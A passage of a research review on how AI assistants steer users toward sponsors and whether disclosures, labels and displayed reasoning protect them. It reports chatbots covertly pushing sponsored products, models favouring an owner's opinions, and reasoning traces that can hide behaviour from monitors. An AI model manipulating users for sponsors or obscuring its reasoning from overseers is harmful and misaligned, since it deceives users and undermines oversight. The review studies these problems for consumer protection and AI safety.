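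*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes an audit to measure this kind of steering in travel assistants. A simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once after a message from a model that knows the commissions and once after a plain factual description. In 143 borderline cases, the message from the commission-aware model raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points when one model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when another did. The smaller increase wasn't statistically significant in this sample. No people took part, so real travellers might react differently.

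Liu also points out a practical problem with labels. In a list of ten hotels, a "Sponsored" tag shows people which ones to discount, but an assistant that condenses the list into one sentence of advice leaves nowhere to put the tag.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles and expected to receive it. The researchers' software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

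About 400 people used each of these five versions of the shop:

- Search: a search engine listed sponsored books first, without labels.
- Neutral chatbot: a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally.
- Persuading chatbot: the chatbot had instructions to push people strongly towards sponsored books and never to reveal this.
- Persuading chatbot with labels: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but people read beforehand that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
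- Subtle chatbot: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without their noticing.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

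Using a neutral chatbot instead of search made no significant difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbots were instructed to persuade. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models that powered the chatbots.

The warning and labels together reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not significant. The standard error was about 3.5 points, which gives a rough 95% interval:

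−5.7 ± 1.96 × 3.5 ≈ −12.6 to +1.1

So the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 or 13 points to a rise of about one. A modest benefit is quite possible, and a fall of 12 points would matter to a shop with millions of customers. Correcting for the researchers' ten comparisons between the five versions widens the interval to between −15.2 and +3.8.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The researchers tested the persuading chatbot in January 2026 and the version with labels in February, as separate studies. People weren't randomly assigned between the two versions, so the groups might have differed in other ways. Everyone who saw the labels also read the warning, so the researchers can't tell what either would have done alone.

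### Why did so few people report bias?

Labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, from 17.9% to 35.1%. This measure is the share of the books a person named as favoured that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The score with labels was low mainly because 60% of people reported no bias. Those who did report bias averaged 87.3%.

Some of those people had probably seen the labels. The researchers asked whether people noticed any "bias", and someone who saw a label as ordinary, honest advertising could reasonably answer no. The researchers suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't connect the sponsorship with the chatbot's arguments for those books.

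After the experiment, people could keep their book or take $1 instead, and their choices fit that explanation. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. With labels, the share of people who kept their book fell from 38.8% to 33.8%. Without labels, it fell almost as much, from 37.6% to 32.4%. If people had already learned all they wanted to know from the labels, the revelation should have changed fewer minds in that group. But the researchers also described the study as one about AI manipulation, which may have bothered people more than learning that a book was sponsored.

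Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the revelation. In the group with labels, 23 of roughly 155 switched to the dollar. Those who kept their book may have had little to regret, because the software picked each sponsored book at random from the catalogue's five best matches for the request. People in all five groups were about equally confident that their book suited them. A shopper who ignored the label therefore risked much less than a traveller who pays twice the price for a flight.

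The labels may also have marked the wrong text. The researchers found that the models praised sponsored books lavishly in nearly every conversation. The models also described other books flatly or with caveats, and the more they did so in a conversation, the more likely it was to end in a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests one reason labels might fail. Suppose two books both deserve 7 out of 10, and the chatbot makes the sponsored one sound like an 8 and the other like a 5. A reader who sees the label and takes a point off the sponsored book still prefers it, by 7 to 5, because the label doesn't show that the other book was undersold.

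In the version with labels, the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Blog readers in an earlier experiment seem to have drawn a similar conclusion on their own.

### Warnings before a political conversation

A warning did better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political topic, discussed it with a chatbot for at least three exchanges and then gave their opinion again. The first used GPT-4.1 and was about housing policy. The second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 topics, including the minimum wage and the death penalty. The chatbot argued against anyone who started with a clear opinion.

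Before the conversation, some people read a short general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the chatbot would take.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%.

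The estimate of "about half" is less precise than that interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Without a warning, opinions moved by 8.4 points on average, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so their ratio isn't a proper estimate, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the method.

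Another problem could make the warnings look weaker than they were. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even without any persuasion. Because the chatbot mostly argued against people's opinions, some of this drift was counted as persuasion. A warning can't prevent drift, so it may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than was measured.

Naming the chatbot's side did not detectably improve the warning. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points, and the one that named the side reduced it by 3.5 (p = 0.86 for the difference). With only about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate extra benefit. People may also not have needed the information, since a chatbot that keeps disputing their opinion makes its side obvious. A travel assistant's preference for one hotel chain is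 much harder to spot, so naming the sponsor might help more there.

### When the model is right

Orchinik and Rand found that the warning caused no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which suggests that it didn't make them suspicious of everything. But they tested it only against a chatbot set up to change people's minds, on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They leave open whether the warning would also weaken persuasion that benefits people.

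*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) offers some evidence that labels and warnings might protect people. Between December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison surveyed 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one of these views with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' consensus and not to make up evidence.

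Before the conversation, people saw one of four screens:

- no information;
- a general notice that AI systems may still show some bias despite efforts to make them balanced;
- a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the political party the person opposed;
- the same warning with true statements linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, and a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians.

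The researchers measured agreement with the mistaken view on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 1.20 points without a notice, by 0.93 with the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 with the longer one. The partisan warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken view was 34.4% without a notice and 22.1% with the longer warning. The general notice had no detectable effect.

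Both partisan warnings consisted of true or plausible statements, but neither was evidence that the model's argument about tax or rent was wrong. People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more. That would be a good response to a manipulative chatbot, but here it helped them keep a mistaken belief. They also trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

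This drawback may be smaller than it appears from the figures. The account of what economists agree on came from the model itself. Some of the topics also mix facts with political values, such as whether a government in financial trouble should cut spending as a household would, so someone who resisted the argument on those topics wasn't necessarily wrong.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how often the model misleads people. Suppose 100 people each talk to a model that misleads 20 of them and gives the other 80 accurate information, and that it persuades 30% of each group. Without a warning, six people adopt a false belief and 24 adopt a true one. A warning that removes a quarter of all persuasion would, on average, prevent 1.5 people from adopting a false belief and six from adopting a true one.

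More generally, let m be the share of conversations in which the model misleads, p the chance that it persuades someone, and r the share of persuasion that the warning removes. If a false belief does harm H and a true one does good G, then:

net benefit per conversation = r × p × [m × H − (1 − m) × G]

In the example, m is 0.2, so the warning does more good than harm only if a false belief does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good. Making the warning stronger raises r, which multiplies the benefit and the harm equally, so it can't turn a harmful warning into a helpful one. To be helpful, such a warning would have to reduce misleading persuasion more than accurate persuasion, or appear only when the model is likely to mislead. A label on a sponsored book at least appears only where there is a sponsor, although the sponsored book may still be the best choice. *Commercial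 Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* didn't measure how many people the labels deterred from choosing a book they would have liked.

### Why did some notices work better than others?

The results are easier to compare on a common scale:

share of persuasion removed = (persuasion without notice − persuasion with notice) ÷ persuasion without notice

Sponsored books made up 26.8% of choices with the neutral chatbot. The persuading chatbot raised that share by 34.4 points, and the warning and labels reduced the increase by 5.7 points, or about 17%.

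| Notice | Share of persuasion removed | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Books: warning and "Sponsored" labels | 17% | −3% to 37% |
| Economics: AI may show some bias | 2% | −12% to 17% |
| Economics: training data favours the other party | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| Economics: the same, plus the chief executive's politics | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Politics: models can be prompted to persuade | 46% | 33% to 58% |

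The intervals in the first two rows are slightly too narrow, because they were calculated as if the amount of persuasion without a notice were known exactly. Even so, the labels on the books may have worked about as well as the partisan warnings. The results differ most clearly between the general notice DiGiuseppe and Robison used and the general warning Orchinik and Rand used.

The wording of the two warnings may explain why their effects differed. Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility that someone had told the model to manipulate the reader. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as something left over after the developers had tried to remove it, which sounds more like a technical fault. A reader has more reason to argue with a manipulator than with a slightly faulty tool. But the models were also doing different things, and a vague notice may weaken a truthful case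 for a view that most economists share less than it weakens a one-sided case on a contested issue. Only an experiment that used both texts in the same conversation could separate these explanations.

Prior opinions probably explain some of the difference between politics and books. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case against the death penalty can keep their old opinion, but a shopper who distrusts a recommendation still has to pick something, and most of what they know about the other books comes from the same chatbot. The researchers had also asked people not to look up the books elsewhere. However, people in the economics experiment had prior opinions too, and the general notice still didn't help them.

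Timing is a less likely explanation. All three sets of researchers warned people before the conversation, while the book labels stayed on the screen as people chose. If a reminder at the moment of decision mattered most, the labels should have worked best. But none of these experiments varied the timing, so a late reminder might still help when added to an early warning.

How the researchers measured persuasion could also matter. A 100-point scale detects a small loss of confidence, but a shopper who becomes slightly less keen on a sponsored book may still choose it. Yet in the economics experiment, the longer warning cut complete reversals of opinion by over a third, so a warning can also change an all-or-nothing result.

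In all of these experiments, a shopper could refuse just by clicking on a different book, whereas a patient would have to find another doctor. The difficulty of refusing therefore can't explain why the labels did so little. People may have ignored them because they had little reason to resist a popular book that matched their request and that they didn't have to pay for. If so, a "Sponsored" label should work better on a flight that costs $600 more than the alternative. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Maier and colleagues tested this, because they studied what models recommend and not what people then buy.

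## Which findings about human advisers carry over to language models?

People correct too little for a model's biased advice, much as they do for a person's, but they probably feel less pressure to please a chatbot. The closest parallel to human advisers who exaggerate after disclosure is the company behind a model, which can adjust the model's advice until it sells. Displayed reasoning also lets a few expert readers find a bias that affects every user, and some have done so. A doctor's or broker's disclosure mostly lacks this benefit.

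### How a model differs from an adviser with a conflict of interest

The findings about disclosure apply most directly to labels and to the rare summary that discloses an interest. A broker who says "I earn a commission on this fund" is disclosing a motive, which gives the client a reason to doubt the recommendation. A reasoning summary that cites a hotel's location and reviews corresponds to the adviser's sales pitch in the human experiments, because it supports the recommendation.

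A human broker both gives the advice and collects the commission, but when a language model gives the advice, the money goes to others. With a travel assistant, for example, a developer trains the model, an operator writes its instructions, and a hotel chain pays the operator. If the instructions list the chain as a partner, the model can at least mention that. But if the bias came from training, the prompt may contain nothing about the deal, and only the companies could disclose it.

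Even a model trained to be candid might not be able to report its own bias. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a reasoning trace can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write text to reach the answer, even though the text doesn't describe the computation. Or it may carry information in word choices that look ordinary to a reader.

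Human advisers have a similar problem. Cain and Banker worry about doctors who sincerely believe their own biased advice. Even if these doctors can't detect the bias, they can tell patients about the payments behind it, whereas a model that picked up a bias in training may have no such simple fact to report.

### Do people discount a machine's advice more than a person's?

The closest comparison comes from Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants had 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much to invest each time. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units each period, the final value is proportional to:

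provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91

provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97

A is better at 50 units (43.7 to 42.7), and B is better at 100 units (91.2 to 89.2). There is always a better provider, however the index changes, but only 63.7% of people chose it without advice.

Others discussed the choice with an adviser who promoted one of the two providers at random. These are the shares who chose the better provider:

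| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Disclosure did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, the share of people who resisted was 0.8 percentage points higher with disclosure than without it, with a standard error of 4.0. Disclosure could therefore still have a benefit of up to about nine points, almost a third of the damage the chatbot did, so an effect as modest as that of the "Sponsored" labels on books remains possible.

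The disclosure was also weaker than it could have been. Investors learned that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which provider triggered it. The same group learned that the chatbot came from their bank, which may have reassured some people and offset the warning.

Chatbot advice also swayed people who were good at the task. Among those who had invested enough to make provider B the better choice, 87.7% chose it without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the other provider.

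The chatbots steered people more than ordinary human advisers did, but this doesn't prove that people discount a machine less. Every human adviser's interest was disclosed, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure weakens human advice more than chatbot advice. The chatbots also seem to have argued better. Another model rated the persuasiveness of the conversations on a nine-point scale, and the chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Allowing for these ratings cut the chatbots' advantage from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, although the advantage was 6.3 points when the researchers also allowed for differences in style.

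*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) reports an experiment using screened texts of comparable quality. People followed advice encouraging dishonesty as often when an AI had written it as when a person had, and knowing the source made no difference. Together, the two studies suggest that the quality of the argument matters more than who or what produced it.

Another, more basic reason to expect weak correction to carry over is that suggested figures influenced students in Cain and Moore's experiment even when a notice said the figures were random. If anchoring works without an adviser, it should also work when the adviser is a language model.

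A disclosure can succeed if it gives people information that is easier to use than a motive, such as how effective the adviser is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read game-show transcripts and judged who was lying. With help from a poor AI adviser, they did worse than they would have alone, but they recovered once they learned how effective the adviser was. Someone who knows that an adviser is often wrong can ignore it, but a traveller can't learn from a sponsor's name how often the assistant's recommendations are bad.

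### Does openness make a model seem more expert or honest?

Patients and blog readers sometimes took a disclosure as a sign of expertise. Users could read a model's disclosure the same way, since some of the chatbots in the bookshop experiment presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. A summary can raise trust even without a disclosure, as the study of logic problems found.

There is less reason to expect a model to seem honest when it confesses bias, because the evidence for that effect is weak even with human advisers. Lower trust in a model might not protect users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's conduct in a personal matter as justified.

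### Do people feel pressure to please a chatbot?

Chatbots seem to create some social pressure, but less than people do. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes an experiment in which people told a human or AI adviser about an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own. They justified their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI.

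The pressure also depends on how human the chatbot seems. According to the Mendoza School of Business, people making sensitive purchases don't feel this pressure with a clearly non-human chatbot, but if a human-looking profile picture leaves them unsure, they treat it as a person to be safe. Worcester State University's *When AI Chatbots Are a Little too Personal* reports that people avoid chatbots for sensitive questions because they fear judgment, but its participants were comparing a chatbot with a search engine. The two results are compatible if using a chatbot feels more social than using a search engine and less social than dealing with a person.

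Embarrassment about one's own behaviour differs from discomfort about refusing advice. Research on conformity is closer to the latter, but its results are mixed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) summarises studies in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but conformed more strongly to robots when the right answer was uncertain. In uncertain cases, people may be treating the robot's answer as evidence rather than trying to please the robot.

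The fund experiment is a more direct test, because a real person stood to gain from the investor's choice. In the die-roll experiment, disclosing such an interest made people much more likely to follow bad advice. With the bank's chatbot, disclosure barely changed how often investors followed the advice. However, the investors were not officially told which choice would pay the bank, so the disclosure sounded less like a request.

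If this difference holds up, disclosure through a model avoids one of the worst side effects of disclosure in person, the pressure it puts on the person being advised. A companion chatbot with a name, a face and a long history with the user could bring back some of that pressure.

### Who exaggerates when the adviser is a machine?

Moral licensing requires an adviser who can feel less guilty after disclosing a conflict of interest, and strategic exaggeration requires one who expects the advisee to discount the advice. A model might imitate either pattern because it learned from text by people who behave this way. Researchers could test this by telling a model that a "Sponsored" label will appear beside its answer and checking whether it then promotes the sponsor more. But a model can't react to the wording of its reasoning summary because it never receives that summary.

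The company behind the model is a more likely source of exaggeration. An operator whose terms of service mention sponsored recommendations may feel free to promote sponsors harder because customers have been warned. It can also measure how much customers discount its recommendations, which a human adviser would have to guess. Suppose labels cut the sponsored share of customers' choices at a bookshop from 61% to 55%, roughly as they did in the experiment. The shop could try new instructions for the chatbot until the figure returned to 61%. This would have the same effect as strategic exaggeration, even if nobody at the shop had thought about why customers were resisting. However, this is a prediction from the human experiments, and researchers have not observed it in a real shop.

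Penalties can influence a model directly, at least when they appear in its instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested how often models complied with a rule worded as optional:

| Model | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52% | 54% | 71% | 91% |

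But an operator that wants to promote a sponsor has no reason to write such a fine into the instructions. A penalty would protect users only if it cost the operator money.

Penalties and reputation could work better against these companies than against doctors. Cain and Banker object that a real adviser can nearly always excuse a biased recommendation. A company could just as easily excuse its model for recommending one sponsored flight. But researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times with the sponsor's name and a thousand times without it, which nobody can do with a doctor. If the recommendation keeps changing with the name, the company can no longer use that excuse.

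Exposing a problem may not be enough to get it fixed when the fix is expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning trace than earlier models. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI released the model despite considerable scrutiny, and they conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

### Why a company might want the reasoning to look good

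If customers can read a trace, its developer has a reason to make it presentable. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) lists this among the incentives to train traces directly, because a trace shown to users has to comply with usage policies and a model's unpolished reasoning may not. Training a model to keep undesirable content out of its traces can remove the content without removing the behaviour. The paper suggests showing users a summary instead, as OpenAI was already doing.

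*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a similar argument, that a trace is valuable for oversight because training has shaped it to help reach the answer, not to look a particular way. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), leading developers do avoid directly training the style or content of traces.

Developers may accidentally reward a model for how its reasoning looks, even when they intend not to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses errors that Anthropic reported. In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the system that scored the model had access to its reasoning trace, so the model could have earned reward for how the trace looked. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had nothing to do with pleasing customers.

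Redwood Research suspects that ordinary training on answers matters more than these accidents. Models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so a habit they learn in one may spread to the other. If so, training a model to sound impartial in its answers could also make its traces sound impartial, even if the developer never scores a trace.

These arguments give a company reason to leave the trace unpolished, but little reason to do the same with the summary. Polishing the summary doesn't interfere with the company's own monitoring, and customers may like the result. Customer ratings would be a poor safeguard. In the fund experiment, people rated the chatbot without a disclosed interest 4.08 on a five-point scale when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A company that chose summaries by customer satisfaction could easily end up with the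 most reassuring ones without deciding to hide a bias.

### Does disclosure replace removing the bias?

A company that shows its model's reasoning can say that users were free to check it, which shifts responsibility to the people who know least about the company's deals and the model's training. Cain and Banker think that perhaps the most consequential harm of disclosure is that a company or regulator relying on it may do less about the conflict itself. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, decided in about half of the cases it reviewed that listing a doctor's conflict on its website was enough, although some of those conflicts may have needed nothing more.

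Even a small amount of substitution can outweigh the benefit of a summary. In the earlier example with invented numbers, summaries protected users from seven of every 100 biased answers. Let a be the chance that the operator removes the bias if it shows no summaries, and b the chance if it does show them. On average, the number of biased answers that users avoid, out of 100, is:

without summaries: 100a

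with summaries: 100b + 7 × (1 − b)

If a is 20% and b is 10%, users avoid 20 biased answers without summaries and only 16.3 with them. The summaries protect some people but leave users worse off overall, because the operator is now less likely to fix the problem.

No one knows how often this happens, and the law can prevent it. Greubel and colleagues point out that US brokers can't satisfy their duty to retail customers through disclosure alone, and that EU investment firms must still act in the client's best interests after disclosing a limited product range. But these rules cover financial advice, not hotels or phones.

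### When expert readers find the bias

The best reply to the substitution argument is that displayed reasoning can also help get a bias fixed. If one reader recognises a bias and publicises it, the company may correct it for everyone, including people who never open a summary.

This has happened at least twice with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who was the biggest spreader of misinformation, and its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this once. An xAI co-founder confirmed that an employee had added an instruction to ignore sources accusing either man of spreading misinformation, according to Fortune (2025). The company withdrew it after users complained. Users could also read Grok's standing instructions, so the displayed reasoning wasn't their only clue.

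The second case is better evidence, because the instructions would not have revealed the problem. In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. The displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel" (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). The instructions Willison obtained from the model did not mention Musk's views. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars. Within days, xAI acknowledged that the model had been searching for its owner's opinions to align itself with the company, and told it to stop.

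The search was the most revealing part of that display. A search query records something the model did, so it is harder to disguise than a stated reason. A user who saw only a polished paragraph about weighing several perspectives would have learned much less.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used displayed traces more systematically. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored articles. For 72 topics, about 11%, the trace contained keywords from the question but the answer contained none. This didn't happen with any of 20 harmless topics. Counting keywords is crude, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words, but the researchers couldn't have made the comparison without the trace.

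Large numbers of users make such discoveries more likely. If each person who encounters a bias has a chance q of recognising and publicising it, and n people encounter it independently, then:

P(someone exposes it) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, the chance that any one user catches the bias, is one in 10,000. The chance that at least one user catches it is about 10% with 1,000 users and over 99.99% with 100,000. Users are therefore much more likely to catch a biased answer about a famous conflict than one about mortgages in a single town, which fewer people ask about. But if the displayed reasoning doesn't reveal the bias, as in most of the loan decisions described earlier, q may be close to zero, and extra readers would barely improve the chance of catching it.

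Outside evaluators, as well as customers, can be the expert readers. Davies and Bearman describe a pilot assessment in which developers gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to raw traces under agreed terms. METR could read what a summary leaves out, and such access could bring many of the benefits of expert scrutiny without making the traces public. But it depends on the developer's cooperation and on the evaluator asking the right questions. By contrast, the users who caught Grok consulting Musk's views acted on their own initiative and didn't need permission to publish what they found.

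## Which design choices help users?

The best-supported choice is to show unbiased advice beside the biased advice, so users don't have to guess how much to discount it. Making companies disclose their conflicts of interest can also help if it leads them to avoid the conflicts. Designs that make people think before accepting an answer reduce overreliance, but they often lead people to reject more good advice too. Most of this evidence is about human advisers or AI answers that were wrong rather than biased.

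### Who discloses, and when

In the die-roll experiment, the adviser disclosed the conflict in person and then watched the advisee choose. Sah and colleagues changed these conditions in three later experiments with 337 pairs, but advisers still earned a reward only if the advisee took the worse die.

| Experiment | How the advisee learned of the conflict and chose | Took the worse die |
|---|---|---|
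| Source | Adviser disclosed it | 75% |
| | Note from the experimenters | 53% |
| Shared knowledge | Adviser disclosed it | 77% |
| | Note, and the adviser knew about the note | 60% |
| | Note, and the adviser didn't know | 43% |
| Privacy | Adviser disclosed it, advisee chose in private | 42% |
| | No disclosure, advisee chose in private | 12% |
| | Adviser disclosed it, advisee chose in public, then could change in private | 71%, then 41% |
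| | No disclosure, advisee chose in public, then could change in private | 21%, then 21% |

People trusted the advice about equally whether they learned of the conflict from the adviser or from a note. The note therefore seems to have reduced the pressure without weakening the warning.

All of these changes made disclosure less harmful, but none made it protective. Only the privacy experiment included people who received no disclosure, and they did better than everyone else. Even in private, 42% chose the worse die after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one. The adviser had still disclosed the conflict in person before leaving, and the advisee knew that choosing the worse die would earn the adviser a $5 voucher, so advisees may still have felt some pressure.

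No experiment combined an outside note with a private choice, which would be closest to the situation of someone using an AI assistant. And most advisers recommended the worse die, so the experiments can't show whether the same changes would lead people to reject good advice.

In-person disclosure had a similar effect when the adviser knew more than the advisee, as an AI assistant often does. In another experiment, each die had a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about. Disclosure raised the share of people who took the worse die from 55% to 82%.

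For an assistant, the outside source could be a web browser or a consumer organisation. The gain would probably be smaller than with human advisers, because chatbots seem to create less social pressure and people usually decide in private anyway. A right to cancel an order would give users a second chance like the one in the privacy experiment, at some cost to the seller.

A notice before the advice might also stop people from anchoring on it. Robertson (2010) tested this in *Biased Advice* with an online version of the coin-jar experiment. The 743 participants saw photographs of the original jars, and most also saw advice based on what the original advisers had suggested. Robertson measured errors against the value that well-informed advisers had privately put on each jar.

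With a biased adviser, the average error was $6.25 when the notice came before the advice and $6.49 when it came after, a difference that could easily be chance. On the first jar alone, the errors were $4.57 and $5.63, a significant difference. The first jar may be the better guide to a single purchase, although Robertson analyzed it separately only after finding little difference overall. But even on the first jar, an early notice did no better than no notice. The average error was only $4.28 among people who received no notice and got the milder advice that advisers give when their conflict is hidden.

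Robertson also tried telling people how large the bias was. One group read that advisers paid in this way suggested values $7.68 higher, on average, than advisers paid for accuracy. They could have subtracted that amount, but their average error was $6.95, no better than with the plain notice. Some people did subtract it. The share who did at least as well as a typical person with an unbiased adviser rose from 11% to 21% (p = 0.06). Others ignored the advice completely, which was a mistake because people without any advice erred by $9.76.

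An assistant could show what it would have recommended without the sponsor, so users wouldn't have to estimate the sponsor's influence themselves. No study appears to have tested this.

### A comparison instead of a recommendation

Users can sometimes remove a bias by changing what they ask for. Maier and colleagues added one of four short instructions to a user's request for a flight, while the system prompt still encouraged the model to favour sponsors. The table shows how often the models then recommended the expensive sponsored flight:

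| Added to the request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table brought the rate to zero on nine of the 12 models, and the highest rate among the other three was 8%. This was far more effective than rewriting the system prompt. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o in its system prompt to serve only the customer, the model still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

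The most effective instruction asked for a table and gave the model a rule for choosing. The rule alone produced most of the reduction on the open-weight models, and the researchers didn't test a table without the rule. So a user who asks for a table and then for "the best one" can't count on the same result.

To use this method, users have to suspect that the assistant favours someone, know that a request like this helps, and have a rule that fits what they want. "Cheapest acceptable" works for choosing between two flights with similar schedules. But the cheapest laptop or mortgage may be a poor choice, and a vaguer rule leaves more room for the sponsor's influence. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser takes less thought, but it was the least effective of the four instructions.

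The models also had only two flights to compare, both in the prompt. In a shop with thousands of products, the assistant would first have to choose which products and features to include in the table, and a sponsor could influence both choices. A table of three sponsored laptops might be accurate and still leave out the best buy.

An app could show a comparison by default, so users wouldn't need to know to ask for one. They would still have to read it. This study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the comparison would help them choose better.

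Maier and colleagues think comparisons are unlikely to help users in financial distress, because they doubt such users could shop around. In another test, a user described being in financial distress, and the sponsors were payday lenders. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 96% of cases, and the OpenAI models did so every time. The researchers see safety training as the only available remedy.

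### Opposing arguments and second opinions

An assistant could also argue against its own recommendation. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an early test of this idea, asked 80 people to judge whether difficult factual claims were true. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with a single explanation, another saw arguments for and against the claim, a third read passages from Wikipedia, and a fourth had no help.

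| Correct judgments | When the single explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Arguments on both sides protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes but also made them doubt it when it was right. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of right explanations, the change in correct judgments from showing both sides, in percentage points, is:

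21 × (1 − a) − 14 × a

Showing arguments for and against a claim helps users more than a single explanation only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so the single explanation was better overall. The 40% threshold is very rough because each group had only 16 people. The later exam study also found the lowest false trust when users saw arguments for and against, but its differences could be due to chance.

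On these figures, an assistant shouldn't always argue against itself. It might do so only when a sponsor is involved, because biased answers are more likely then. But if the same model writes both arguments under the sponsor's instructions, it could deliberately make the argument against the sponsor weak. The Wikipedia passages avoided that problem and gave similar protection, though people took about two and a half minutes per claim with them, compared with one minute with the single explanation.

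The evidence for an independent second opinion is stronger. Robertson gave some participants advice from both a biased and an unbiased adviser:

| Advice about the coin jars | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | $9.76 |
| Biased adviser, conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
| Biased adviser, conflict hidden | $4.85 |
| Unbiased adviser, interests not mentioned | $4.71 |
| Unbiased adviser, with a note that the adviser is paid for accuracy | $3.56 |
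| Both advisers, interests not mentioned | $3.97 |
| Both advisers, interests disclosed | $2.75 |

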